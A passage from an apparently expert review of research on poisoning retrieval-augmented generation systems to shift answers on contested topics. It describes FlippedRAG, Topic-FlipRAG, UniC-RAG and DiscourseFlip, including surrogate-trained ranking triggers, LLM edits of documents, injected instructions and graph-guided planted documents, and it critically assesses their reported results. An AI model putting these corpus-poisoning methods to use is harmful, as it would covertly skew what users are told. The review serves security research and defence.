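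The preprint tests one retriever, coCondenser, with the generators Llama-3-8B and Qwen1.5-14B. *FlippedRAG* adds the retrievers Contriever and ANCE and tests Llama-3-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and Vicuna-13B as generators. Its surrogate is a public BERT model already trained to rank MS MARCO passages. In both papers, ASV depends on the direction of the stance change, unlike in *Topic-FlipRAG*.

### How much the copying contributed

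The surrogate and the real retriever shared about six of their top ten passages. The overlap was 62.6% for Contriever, 61.9% for coCondenser and 56.7% for ANCE, and the preprint reports 62.3% for its own pair. PAT's original surrogate reached 77.2%.

It is hard to say how much of this agreement comes from the copying, because two competent rankers will agree on many passages anyway. A faithful copy of Contriever would have reproduced its mistakes, but the copy was better than Contriever at finding relevant passages. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the first relevant result, was 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the original.

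In a more informative test, Chen and colleagues compared triggers computed on the trained surrogate with triggers computed on the same public model before it had learned anything about the target. The trained surrogate's triggers did better in all six combinations of retriever and target stance. On average, they raised the target side's share of the top three by 0.32, or roughly one document, compared with 0.24 for the untrained model's triggers. With Llama-3 as the generator, about 47% of answers moved toward the target with the trained surrogate and 33% with the untrained model.

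Even without an attack, when the researchers asked an unpoisoned system the same questions twice, with Contriever as the retriever, 10% to 20% of the second answers were closer to the target, 15% on average. Measured from that baseline, the untrained public model produced more than half of the attack's effect. Never disclosing the retrieved documents would therefore weaken this attack but wouldn't stop it.

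### From ranking to answer

The retrievers that were easier to manipulate also produced larger shifts in the answers. With Contriever, the target side's share of the top three rose by 0.37, about 48% of answers moved toward the target across the three generators, and ASV was 0.54. With coCondenser, the share rose by 0.22, and 37% of answers moved toward the target, with an ASV of about 0.35. ANCE was close to Contriever on all three measures.

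The unpoisoned system had an average ASV of only 0.06, because random changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. This makes the ASV result for Contriever fairly convincing. The success rate needs a larger correction. Out of 30 questions, about 14 or 15 answers moved toward the target under attack and four or five did so without it, so the attack can explain roughly ten.

It is less certain that these answers moved only because the generator received different arguments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for any opinion in the trigger text. A trigger at the start of a document could influence the generator as well as the retriever. Giving the generator the same promoted documents without their triggers could have separated the two effects.

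### What "16.7%" and "50%" measure

According to its abstract, FlippedRAG improves the average attack success rate by 16.7% over baseline methods. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but the number matches FlippedRAG's average gain in success rate over PAT triggers computed without copying the retriever. The gain was 20.0 percentage points with "supporting" as the target and 13.3 points with "opposing".

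On 30 questions, those gains amount to six and four answers, or five on average. That is not much larger than the three to six answers that moved toward the target when the researchers asked an unpoisoned system again. The trained surrogate's consistent lead across retrievers suggests that the gain is real, but its size is very uncertain. The paper also gives one of the results behind it, FlippedRAG's success rate, as 63.33% in one place and 53.33% in two others. If the lower figure is correct, the average gain is 11.7 points.

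In the comparison with other methods, a version of PoisonedRAG adapted to opinions did better than FlippedRAG on three of the four measurements of the answers, although the abstract's wording also suggests that FlippedRAG beat the other methods in general. FlippedRAG's advantage over PoisonedRAG is that its texts are harder to detect, since PoisonedRAG's texts contain the question.

The abstract also reports a "50% directional shift" in opinion polarity across four domains, which matches an average ASV. The mean of the 24 domain measurements (four domains, two target stances and three generators) is 0.50 on the scale from 0 to 2, or half a step. That mean would result if half of the answers moved by one step, or if a quarter switched sides completely, so it doesn't mean that half of the answers changed sides. Across the same measurements, an average of 44% of answers moved toward the target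 by any amount.

### Domains

The table gives ASV by domain. For FlippedRAG, the ASV values span the three generators, and the table also gives the change in the target side's share of the top three.

| Domain | ASV in the 2024 preprint (Qwen1.5, Llama-3) | FlippedRAG, target "supporting": change in top-three share | ASV | FlippedRAG, target "opposing": change in top-three share | ASV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
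| Government | −0.17, 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.54 to 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.85 |
| Education | 0.42, 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.71 to 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Society | 0.42, 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Health | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 to 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.67 |

In the preprint, answers to questions about government shifted least, and Qwen1.5's shifted slightly away from the target. Chen and colleagues suggested that the generators' developers might have fine-tuned them on government material. A year later, in FlippedRAG, answers to government questions shifted most. FlippedRAG attributes this to the retriever, whose rankings for government and education were easier to manipulate. Llama-3-8B was a generator in both studies, and its ASV on government questions was 0.25 in the preprint and 0.85 or 0.38 in FlippedRAG, depending on the target. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning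 had protected it.

The explanation based on rankings fits the other rows poorly. On education, the attack raised the target side's share of the top three by 0.42 in both directions, yet the answers moved several times as far toward "supporting" as toward "opposing". On society, the ranking changed more for "supporting", but the answers changed more for "opposing". The starting point may explain some of this, because an answer that already matches the target cannot move any closer to it.

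Chance may explain just as much of the difference between domains. FlippedRAG's percentages are consistent with groups of only thirteen questions on government, nine on health, seven on education and six on society. The preprint's values are consistent with twelve answers per domain, and if that is the number, the −0.17 for government is a net movement of two steps. The preprint reports no repeated runs on an unpoisoned corpus, so readers can't tell how many of its shifts would have happened without poisoning. I wouldn't conclude from either paper that any domain is more vulnerable than another.

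### Are opinion questions more exposed than factual ones?

Both papers argue that attacks on opinions are more dangerous than attacks on facts, because fact-checking and the generator's own training can correct a planted falsehood, such as one about who runs a company. Neither paper tests attacks on factual questions. FlippedRAG does test its experimental system on Wikipedia-based factual questions, but without any poisoning, to show that the system answers them reasonably well. The system's accuracy with three retrieved documents was 67%.

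The closest comparison between factual and opinion questions involves RobustRAG, a defence that has the generator answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which RobustRAG held the success rate of attacks on factual questions to around 5% or less, and they compare this with their own results on opinions. The attacks, questions and measures of success all differed, so the comparison can't show that the type of question caused the difference in results.

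There is also evidence that factual answers are very vulnerable when a system has no defenses. PoisonedRAG's reported 90% success rate was for factual questions, while FlippedRAG shifted fewer than half of its answers. This comparison is no fairer than the other one, since PoisonedRAG's attacker writes entire texts for the attack. But it makes it hard to argue that RAG systems usually correct planted falsehoods on their own.

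The claim is more plausible if it is about defence, because a contested question has no correct answer to check against. Yang and colleagues also contrast factual and contested questions in their introduction but don't test the difference. A test would require running the same attack on matched questions of both kinds, with the same corpus, retriever and generator, and with repeated unpoisoned runs of both.

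### A known question in a small collection

Real attackers would have to compete with many more relevant documents than the attackers in these experiments did. With about 30 passages per topic, three altered documents are about a tenth of what the system holds on that topic. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the corpus from 2,000 to 100,000 documents, the attack became only slightly less effective. But the extra documents came from MS MARCO, a collection built around general web searches, and few of them would be relevant to a question about corporal punishment. The experiment therefore didn't test the attack on a topic with thousands of relevant pages.

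The attack grew stronger as the number of altered documents rose from one to ten, with smaller gains after three, when altered documents could already make up all the documents the generator read. Attacking a service that passes more documents to its generator would presumably require more altered ones.

Knowing the question in advance also matters. The attacker computes each trigger for one wording of the question, and the researchers test that same wording. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues tried PAT triggers across many questions on each topic and found that ASV was only 0.04 to 0.05 higher than in unpoisoned runs. These numbers are not strictly comparable with FlippedRAG's, but they suggest that much of the effect disappears when users ask the question in their own words.

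All of the generators date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could be more or less susceptible. Chen and colleagues think models that follow instructions better are easier to manipulate because they rely more faithfully on the documents. The evidence for this is weak. Llama-3's success rate was about 47% and Vicuna's about 41%, a difference of fewer than two questions out of 30, and Vicuna had the higher ASV.

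### One group behind most of the attacks

FlippedRAG, Topic-FlipRAG and DiscourseFlip, the three main attacks on opinions, share six authors: Zhuo Chen, Yuyang Gong, Jiawei Liu, Miaokun Chen, Wei Lu and Xiaozhong Liu. Jiawei Liu, Wei Lu and Xiaozhong Liu also worked on PAT, the method that produces FlippedRAG's triggers.

The three papers come from a research group building on its own work, so they are not independent confirmations of one another. FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG both use Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to label the stance of answers, so a systematic error in its labels could affect both sets of results. Chen and colleagues have released their code and data, which should make the experiments fairly easy to repeat, but no independent replication of FlippedRAG appears to have been published.

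## Experiments on all the questions of one topic

People rarely ask about a contested topic in the exact words an attacker prepared for. Someone curious about vegetarianism may ask whether meat is bad for the heart, whether cattle warm the climate or whether a plant-based diet is cheaper, and each question retrieves a somewhat different set of documents. FlippedRAG tailored its triggers to one wording of one question. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, Gong and colleagues tried to shift the answers to a set Q of questions on one topic by altering five documents.

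As in FlippedRAG, the attacker wants to maximise the share of questions in Q that the system answers with the target stance, but Q now holds up to 40 questions on one topic. The attacker cannot optimise this share by gradient because the hidden generator returns only text. Gong and colleagues therefore aim for a high average relevance score over all the questions in Q, and rely on the altered documents to sway the answer once they reach the generator.

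The attack has two stages. A language model rewrites parts of each document so that it covers more of the topic, and a gradient search then adds a short adversarial trigger.

### Editing the document's meaning

A document that supports vegetarianism only on health grounds will score poorly on a question about climate, however strongly it supports the target stance. In the editing stage, a language model identifies subtopics missing from the document and adds them by changing words, phrases and sentences.

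Suppose a question about health lies at (1, 0), a question about climate at (0, 1) and the original document at (0.96, 0.28). The document scores 0.96 on health and 0.28 on climate. If a few added phrases about climate move it to (0.8, 0.6), it scores 0.8 on health and 0.6 on climate. If a document needs a score of about 0.55 to reach the top three, the original reaches the generator only for the health question, while the edited version reaches it for both.

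Two limits keep the new version close to the old one. The edit ratio may not exceed 0.2, which lets the attacker change roughly 40 words of a 200-word passage, and the semantic similarity to the original has to stay at or above 0.85. (The paper prints the similarity condition with the inequality reversed, which would admit only heavily changed documents. This looks like a slip, since the stated purpose is to preserve the meaning.)

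The editing runs for five rounds, and a factor t sets how bold the edits are. If no draft meets both limits, t goes down. If a draft meets them with an edit ratio below 0.15, three quarters of the allowance, t goes up. From all the drafts that pass, the attacker keeps the one with the highest mean score on a public ranking model R:

R̄(d) = (1/|Q|) · Σ R(q, d)

The edits also have to preserve the document's stance, which a language model doesn't do by default. When Gong and colleagues switched off the component that enforces the stance at every editing step, the documents drifted toward neutral. The researchers attribute this to the model's own leanings. Another likely reason is that a model asked to fill gaps in a one-sided text tends to add the usual counterarguments. With the component on, the documents kept the target stance in a check on five randomly chosen topics for each side.

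Unlike FlippedRAG's attacker, this attacker changes the arguments themselves as well as which of them the generator receives, and either change can shift the answers.

### Adding one trigger for the whole topic

The trigger is ten tokens long and goes at the end of the edited document d′. The attacker looks for the trigger T that solves

maximise (1/|Q|) · Σ R(q, [d′; T])

The search adapts Collision's method to a set of questions. It combines the gradients from all the questions at each step and favours keywords that occur in those questions. It also scores every candidate trigger together with the edited document, so the trigger complements what the text already covers.

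Each stage makes up for a weakness of the other. The edit adds real content about missing subtopics, which most retrievers should score as relevant and which the generator can use as an argument. But the editing model works from meaning, without information about how a ranking model weighs particular words, so an edited document may rise little in the ranking. The trigger exploits those weights, but its ten tokens are too few to make an argument, and part of its ranking gain on the surrogate does not transfer to another retriever.

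### The topics and the altered documents

Gong and colleagues took their contested topics from ProCon.org, as FlippedRAG did. GPT-4o, acting as a user, wrote the questions on each topic. The questions left after filtering had an average similarity of about 0.7.

The paper describes the dataset as covering more than 80 topics, but *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a guide to rerunning the experiments, gives a total of 42. The results therefore probably cover 42 topics and at most 1,680 questions.

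For each topic and target stance, the researchers altered the five documents on the target side that were least relevant to Q. Even these documents are about the right topic, so the test is less hard than it sounds, though the researchers meant it to be hard. If a topic has about 30 passages, the average that Chen and colleagues gave for the dataset, the five altered ones make up a sixth of the system's passages on that topic and perhaps a third of those on the target side.

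The retriever was Contriever, ANCE or DPR, and it passed three documents to the generator. The generator was Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. The results tables label Qwen2.5-7B as an 8B model.

The attack takes little computing. In the appendix, Gong and colleagues estimate 45 minutes per topic for the edits and 75 minutes for the triggers on a single modest cloud processor, plus the fees for a commercial language model. An attacker's main obstacle would be getting the altered documents into the corpus.

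A separate test of ranking alone used MS MARCO, a web-search collection. It covered 29 topics with about 22 questions each. The questions within a topic were more varied, with an average similarity of about 0.5. For each topic, the researchers took the 1,000 most relevant passages and attacked the one with the lowest average rank.

### How far the documents rose

On MS MARCO, the attacker had full access to the ranking model under attack. Topic-FlipRAG raised its passages in 99.3% of cases, by 521 places on average, compared with 245 for Collision and 208 for PAT. It brought 18.4% of them into the top 50, compared with 2.9% for an adapted PoisonedRAG, the best of the other methods. Even with this access, more than four fifths of the passages stayed outside the top 50, so a generator given only the top three documents would never receive them.

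The ProCon documents were on topic from the start and had fewer competitors. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the target side's share of the top three documents. The number before the slash is for "opposing" as the target, and the number after it is for "supporting". Each of the three documents accounts for 33 points.

| Method | BERT (the surrogate itself) | Contriever | ANCE | DPR |
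|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-FlipRAG | 44.7 / 37.0 | 25.6 / 21.6 | 20.1 / 20.6 | 18.8 / 16.4 |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 18.6 / 14.0 | 12.0 / 8.7 | 14.9 / 9.8 | 14.1 / 8.3 |
| Collision | 23.2 / 20.9 | 8.4 / 8.2 | 10.4 / 7.7 | 6.0 / 5.2 |
| PAT | 17.2 / 13.4 | 7.2 / 4.3 | 12.4 / 9.1 | 5.7 / 2.3 |

Topic-FlipRAG gained the target side an average of half to three quarters of a document against the three hidden retrievers. Contriever was the easiest to manipulate and DPR the hardest.

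All the methods did worse on hidden retrievers than on the surrogate. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of the retrievers, but texts tuned to a BERT model would do worse on almost any other model. Methods that depend more on gradients lost more of their gain. On the hidden retrievers, Collision kept 25% to 45% of the gain it had on the surrogate, while PoisonedRAG, which only inserts a question, kept 59% to 80%. Topic-FlipRAG, which combines ordinary prose with a gradient-based trigger, kept 42% to 58%.

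The comparison favours Topic-FlipRAG in some respects. The adapted PoisonedRAG put one randomly chosen question at the start of each document, although the original attack writes a separate text for every question it targets. Topic-FlipRAG could also rewrite up to a fifth of the document's body, which the other methods left unchanged. The researchers left out the closest forerunner, a topic-oriented ranking attack published by Liu, Zhang and Guo in 2023, because its released code was incomplete. It is therefore hard to say how much of Topic-FlipRAG's lead comes from its design and how much from being allowed to change more of the text.

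### How far the answers moved

With Contriever as the retriever, Topic-FlipRAG reached an ASV of 0.48 to 0.50, compared with 0.24 to 0.25 for a clean system. PoisonedRAG reached 0.33 to 0.38, and Collision and PAT stayed between 0.28 and 0.34. With ANCE and DPR, Topic-FlipRAG reached 0.39 to 0.47. ASV doesn't measure the direction of a change, so these values alone show only that the answers changed more than they would have without an attack.

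The paper's evidence on the direction of the opinion shift comes from the binge-watching topic. One generated question was whether binge-watching is addictive or relaxing. The clean system gave a balanced answer, the system poisoned toward "supporting" focused on relaxation, and the one poisoned toward "opposing" focused on addiction. Another question was a request for opinions on binge-watching trends, and the poisoned systems still answered it from one side, although it practically calls for a range of views.

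Gong and colleagues' tables don't support their claim that Llama was more vulnerable than Qwen across all the baseline methods. With Contriever as the retriever, Qwen's answers moved more than Llama's under Collision, and the two models' answers moved by almost the same amount under Topic-FlipRAG. With ANCE, Llama's answers moved somewhat more than Qwen's.

The next table gives the rise in ASV over the clean system by domain, again with Contriever.

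| Domain | Qwen, target "opposing" | Qwen, target "supporting" | Llama, target "opposing" | Llama, target "supporting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and environment | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Government and politics | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Education | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Society and culture | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

Opinions on education shifted least on average, and the researchers call it the hardest domain. In FlippedRAG, which drew on the same website, education was among the easiest domains to push toward "supporting".

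With both generators, answers on health moved further toward "opposing" and answers on government further toward "supporting". The agreement between the generators is not independent evidence of a pattern, because both read documents that the same retriever had picked from the same poisoned collection. With ANCE as the retriever, the difference on health reverses. Each domain also covers few topics (society and culture has nine, judging by the appendix). These results are no better than FlippedRAG's as a guide to which subjects are vulnerable.

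### Removing one stage at a time

To separate the contributions of the two stages, Gong and colleagues ran the attack without the trigger and then without the edits.

| Version | Target side's share of the top three | Documents out of three | ASV, Llama | ASV, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 42.8% | 1.3 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Edits only | 51.1% | 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Trigger only | 59.4% | 1.8 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
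| Both | 70.2% | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Before the attack, an average of 1.3 of the three documents supported the target side. The full attack raised that to 2.1, a majority. The edits alone added a quarter of a document and the trigger alone added half a document. Together they added about 0.8, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects.

The answers give less clear evidence on whether the two stages reinforce each other. For Llama, the stages raised ASV by 0.10 and about 0.13 separately and by 0.37 together, far more than the sum. For Qwen, they raised it by 0.15 and 0.18 separately and by 0.32 together, about the sum.

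Gong and colleagues conclude that the trigger mainly improves the ranking and the edits mainly sway the answer. The data partly support this, because the edits improved the ranking only half as much as the trigger did but moved the answers nearly as much. The edited text may well influence the generator's answer more than the original text does. The paper doesn't test this directly by putting the original and edited versions of a document in the same position and comparing the answers.

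The full attack scores much higher here than in the main results, at 0.64 for Llama against 0.48 to 0.50, apparently because this experiment covers only one domain. The clean and fully attacked values for both generators are identical to those for society and culture with "opposing" as the target, where ASV rose the most.

This also allows a fairer comparison with PoisonedRAG, whose ASV in the same domain was 0.46 with Llama and 0.38 with Qwen. Inserting a single question did about as well as either of Topic-FlipRAG's stages on its own. With other retrievers, it sometimes did at least as well as the full attack. For example, with DPR and Llama, PoisonedRAG reached 0.58 and Topic-FlipRAG 0.48 on the same domain and target.

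In the appendix, Gong and colleagues say that reruns of the Qwen experiment on this domain should give an ASV of 0.55, within a range of about 0.5 to 0.6. With that much variation, the difference between 0.38 and 0.41 is meaningless, but the gap between using one stage and using both is probably real. The evidence for adjusting t from round to round is also weak, since fixed values of t gave 0.56 to 0.59 with Llama, compared with 0.64 for the adjusted version.

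Real attackers would not choose the least relevant documents. When the researchers altered the five most relevant ones instead, the target side's share of the top three documents rose to 79.2%, and ASV with Llama reached 0.72.

Several minor figures in the paper are inconsistent. The text gives Llama's ASV for society and culture as 0.55, which is Qwen's value in the table. The starting share of the top three is 42.8% in one table and 42.6% in another, and the share with edits only is 51.1% in one place and 52.1% elsewhere. These inconsistencies don't change the overall result, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

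### Why a synthesis passes on the skew

Gong and colleagues argue that questions that require weighing several viewpoints are especially vulnerable to this kind of poisoning. One might expect them to be less vulnerable, since a model that weighs viewpoints shouldn't simply repeat the most prominent one.

The generator receives only three documents, with no information about whether they represent the rest of the corpus. If two of them favour vegetarianism, a fair summary will contain more arguments for it than against it, and a more careful summary will reproduce the imbalance more exactly. The documents also don't contradict one another in a way that would reveal the poisoning, as conflicting documents about a company's chief executive would. For example, an article on how cheap a vegetarian diet is can be consistent with an article on its health risks.

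A rough calculation shows how much a modest change in the mix of documents can matter. Suppose each of the three places goes to the target side independently, with a chance of 42.8% before the attack and 70.2% after it. The chance that the target side holds at least two places then rises from 39% to 79%, and the chance that it holds all three, so that the generator reads nothing from the other side, rises from 8% to 35%. The places aren't independent, and if the altered documents tend to rise together, completely one-sided sets will be even more common.

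The answers moved about half as far as the documents. Each ProCon document counts as either for or against, so on the scale from 0 to 2 a gain of 25.6 points in the top-three share moves the documents' average stance by 0.51. The corresponding rise in ASV was about 0.25, assuming that all of the extra movement was toward the target. Across the three retrievers, two generators and two target stances, the answers moved between 44% and 64% as far as the documents. This fairly steady ratio is good evidence that the ranking drives the answers. The answers presumably move less than the documents because they are hedged, mention the remaining document or reflect the generator's own bias.

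The citations in such an answer would also look normal. *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), a study of another black-box attack, reports that when planted instructions pushed a system toward one side of a contested question, the system tended to cite legitimate documents that took the same side. On factual questions, it had no such documents to cite and often revealed the manipulation. These observations come from a few example cases, but they fit the ProCon experiments, where legitimate documents on the target side filled more than 40% of the top places before any attack.

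### Unseen questions and larger collections

Gong and colleagues measure the attack on the same questions the attacker uses to compute the edits and the trigger, and they report no test on unseen questions. This matters less than it did for FlippedRAG because each topic has up to 40 varied questions. But GPT-4o wrote all of them, and real users may ask about things those questions don't cover or word their questions to reflect their own opinions. Researchers could test the attack on unseen questions by computing it on half of the questions and measuring it on the other half.

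As with FlippedRAG, the results also depend on how many documents the generator reads. Five altered documents can fill all three places here, but at most half of the places in a system that reads ten.

Another limitation is that both generators are small models from 2024. A larger model might recognise that the documents leave out a well-known objection. The corpus is also small, and the researchers didn't measure answers on MS MARCO, the only large collection they used, so the shift of about 0.25 is a better estimate for a small curated library than for web search.

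### Attacks on questions from many topics

Some attacks cover a much wider range of questions but aim to produce something simpler than an opinion. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 100 planted texts to attack 500 questions on unrelated subjects, and up to 2,000 in some tests. The attacker wants the same response to every question, such as a malicious link, a harmful computer command or a refusal to answer.

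The attacker sorts the questions into groups of similar ones (100 here) and writes one text per group, as in Zhong and colleagues' corpus poisoning attack. Geng and colleagues found that the groups should be of equal size. Standard clustering produced two groups with a total of 54 questions, and the texts written for those groups reached the top results for only 53.7% of the questions. With balanced groups, at least one planted text reached the top five results for 84% to 100% of questions, depending on the collection. The largest collection had nearly 48 million passages.

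The attack produced the intended response to 81.2% of questions on average. Only HotpotQA, one of the four collections in the main comparison, reached the figure of over 90% given in the abstract. The attacker had full access to the retriever, unlike the attacker in Topic-FlipRAG.

In UniC-RAG, each planted text has a part that gets it retrieved and a fixed part that steers the generator, by default an injected instruction. When Geng and colleagues lengthened the retrieval part, the text reached the generator more often, but the generator eventually followed it less. An attacker who edits passages to shift opinions largely avoids this trade-off, because a passage about the climate effects of cattle both matches questions about climate and argues for vegetarianism.

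LIAR, the attack in *Glue pizza and eat rocks* (2024), targets sets of similar questions and tries to make the generator produce harmful content. Its results show that the success of such an attack can depend heavily on the generator. Texts built with Llama-2-7B and one document collection succeeded against Llama-2-13B in 35% to 39% of tests, and changing the collection made little difference. The rate fell to about 18% against GPT-3.5. Topic-FlipRAG's results barely changed between Llama and Qwen, perhaps because a plain argument doesn't have to be tuned to a particular model.

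An attack confined to one topic keeps all its altered documents close together, a drawback that UniC-RAG avoids. Anyone who reviewed the 30 or so passages on vegetarianism would find all five altered ones. In *DiscourseFlip* (2026), Gong and colleagues themselves criticise attacks on "narrow topic-local query sets" for their limited reach and poor camouflage.

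## Experiments on networks of related topics

DiscourseFlip, an attack that Gong and colleagues published in June 2026, shifts a model's answers to questions around a sensitive topic. This is meant to avoid scrutiny from operators, who may watch for manipulation in questions that name the topic itself. In the paper's example, an attacker who wants to shape opinion on whether the stock market is in an "AI bubble" plants documents that sway answers about Microsoft's shares, returns on investment and the dot-com bubble. Each answer can look reasonable on its own even though together they favor one view.

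With ten planted documents per topic, 12% to 33% of the answers moved toward the target stance, depending mostly on the retriever.

### A coverage problem

The central topic is the root topic, and each related subtopic has one question that stands for it. The attacker would like the average answer across all these questions to be as close as possible to the target stance. Gong and colleagues replace this aim with a simpler one, which is to sway as many of the questions as possible. If S(p) is the set of questions that document p sways, N is the set of all the questions and M is the largest number of documents the attacker can plant, the problem is to

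maximise |S(p₁) ∪ S(p₂) ∪ … ∪ S(p_M)| / |N|

The union counts each question once, however many documents sway it, so a second document on a subject the attacker has already covered adds nothing. Choosing a fixed number of documents to sway as many questions as possible is therefore an example of the maximum coverage problem. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most experts believe none exists. An algorithm that solved it could also determine whether M sets are enough to cover everything, which is the set cover problem, itself known to be NP-hard. Trying every combination is impractical even for modest numbers, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten documents from a hundred.

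The usual shortcut is a greedy method that picks the document that sways the most questions, then the one that adds the most new questions, and so on. Suppose document A sways 40 questions, B and C sway 30 each, B and C have no questions in common, and A shares 20 with each of them. With a limit of two documents, the greedy method takes A and then adds only ten more questions, for a total of 50, while B and C together sway 60. The greedy method always sways at least 63% as many questions as the best possible selection, and under standard assumptions no fast method can guarantee more.

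DiscourseFlip also builds its documents one at a time and aims each new one at questions the earlier ones missed. The coverage formula is a useful simplification of the attacker's problem, but the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to DiscourseFlip, for two reasons. The attacker cannot see which questions a document really sways, and those questions depend on the other planted documents, which compete for the same five places and may together sway an answer that neither of two would sway alone.

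### How the graph guides the attack

A document limited to 500 tokens of persuasive text can address only a few subjects, so the attacker needs to know which questions are related. DiscourseFlip represents the questions as a graph with two kinds of links.

The links in the statistical layer measure retrieval overlap. For each question, the attacker takes the 50 highest-ranked documents and compares their vocabulary with that of the documents for other questions, giving more weight to higher-ranked documents. If questions about Microsoft's shares and about returns on AI spending bring up similar documents, one planted document has a fair chance of being retrieved for both. The links in the knowledge layer come from a language model prompted to identify causes and implications. For example, poor returns on AI spending would be a reason to expect Microsoft's shares to fall, so an argument about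 one subject can support a conclusion about the other.

The attacker first removes the questions whose answers already match the target stance, then uses PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, to find the most central of the remaining questions. The attacker divides the graph into small groups through two rounds of clustering, one based on how densely the questions are linked and the other on how similar they are.

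To write each planted document, a language model starts with the most central group not yet covered and drafts an argument for the target stance. A surrogate generator answers the group's questions from the draft alone, and another model judges whether the answers support that stance. The attacker revises the draft until the answers to the main questions support it, then tries to extend the draft to a neighbouring group. The attacker keeps the extension only if the answers that already supported the stance still do. Finally, the attacker edits the document to improve its ranking.

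Testing the draft as the only context measures persuasion separately from retrieval, which makes failures easier to diagnose. The test is also easier than the real system, where the draft shares the context with up to four other documents.

### Forty topics and their neighbours

Gong and colleagues chose 40 root topics from ProCon.org and the list of Wikipedia's most edited pages. Some topics are people, such as Joe Biden, and for these stance means a favourable or unfavourable view of the person. GPT-5-mini expanded each topic into a tree of subtopics, and the researchers kept those that matched a Wikipedia entry, an average of 146 per topic. A language model wrote three short opinion questions for each subtopic, and the researchers used one at random, for a total of 5,843 questions.

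To build the corpus, the researchers collected the top 100 web results for every question from Brave Search, a commercial search engine, and split them into 679,402 passages. That is about 17,000 passages per topic, compared with about 30 in the ProCon collection used for the earlier opinion attacks. The ten planted documents make up less than 0.1% of a topic's passages, so this is a much more realistic test of whether an attacker's documents can compete with others for retrieval.

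However, the attacker tunes the documents on the same questions that the researchers use to measure the result, so this isn't a test on unseen questions. The researchers could easily have used the two spare questions for each subtopic to test whether the effect survives a change of wording.

### How many answers moved

The table combines results for both generators, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and both target stances. The other attacks are adapted versions of PoisonedRAG, Topic-FlipRAG and UniC-RAG, each with the same budget of ten documents.

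| Retriever | Questions reached by a DiscourseFlip document | Answers moved toward the target, DiscourseFlip | Answers moved toward the target, other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 39% to 44% | 27% to 33% | 8% to 15% |
| DPR | 21% to 23% | 14% to 18% | 5% to 9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 13% to 16% | 12% to 14% | 4% to 7% |

Even with BGE, the most vulnerable retriever, at most a third of the answers moved toward the target, or about 39 to 47 of the 146 answers in an average topic. Some of the others couldn't move because they already matched the target, but the paper doesn't report how many. The share of answers on the attacker's side before and after the attack would have been more informative.

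The Qwen3-Embedding numbers need a larger correction for the background coverage described earlier, which was 4.5% to 6% for attacks that reached only about 1% of the questions. After subtracting it, DiscourseFlip's coverage is eight or nine percentage points, or about a dozen questions per topic.

Qwen3-Embedding, released in 2025, was the most resistant of the three retrievers. But DPR, from 2020, was more resistant than BGE, from 2023, so age alone doesn't explain the differences. The attacker's surrogate was a BERT model, and BGE and DPR also use BERT. Qwen3-Embedding builds on a newer language model, which may have made the attack transfer less well to it.

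The results also varied by domain. This table is for BGE and Llama-3.1.

| Domain | Questions per topic | Passages per topic | Answers moved, target "opposing" | Answers moved, target "supporting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 104 | 7,900 | 47% | 38% |
| Entertainment | 131 | 10,000 | 36% | 34% |
| Society | 145 | 19,600 | 26% | 22% |
| Politics | 197 | 28,600 | 28% | 21% |

Gong and colleagues suggest that sports was the easiest domain because its corpus is small and its questions are closely related. The fixed budget probably contributed too, since the attacker had ten documents per domain to cover 104 questions in sports but 197 in politics.

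### How large the lead over other attacks is

According to the paper, DiscourseFlip moved 27.1% of the answers toward "supporting" with BGE and Llama, compared with 11.0% for UniC-RAG and 9.0% for Topic-FlipRAG. The paper calls Topic-FlipRAG the strongest other attack, although UniC-RAG's figure in the same table is higher.

The 9.0% also looks wrong. Topic-FlipRAG's overall coverage is 13.2% for "supporting" and 20.3% for "opposing" in the breakdown by domain, but 9.0% and 12.8% in the main table. The domain values average to the higher pair, which is also the only pair that matches the paper's index of efficiency per document. With the higher figures, DiscourseFlip leads by 27.1% to 13.2% for "supporting" and 32.5% to 20.3% for "opposing". It moved about twice as many answers in the "supporting" direction and 1.6 times as many in the "opposing" direction, still a clear lead but much smaller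 than the threefold difference in the text.

The set-up also put the other attacks at a disadvantage. PoisonedRAG's ten documents all contained the root question, although almost all the test questions were different from it. For Topic-FlipRAG, the researchers divided each topic's questions randomly into ten sets and aimed one document at each set. Zhong and colleagues' corpus poisoning experiments had already shown that a text aimed at dissimilar questions scores poorly on most of them, so similar questions should be grouped together. Grouping them this way for Topic-FlipRAG would have been a better test of what DiscourseFlip's graph adds.

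Gong and colleagues also report that their attack used 6.8 documents per 100 questions. This figure is ten documents divided by the 146 questions the attacker targeted, including those whose answers never changed. The attack used 21 to 26 documents per 100 changed answers with BGE, and 50 to 57 with Qwen3-Embedding.

### Being retrieved and being persuasive

Gong and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and repeated the attack on the political topics to see what each part contributes.

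| Version | Questions reached | ASV |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| Without reasoning links | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| Without retrieval-overlap links | 24.4% | 19.3% |
| Similarity clusters only | 41.0% | 24.9% |
| Link-based clusters only | 28.4% | 23.2% |
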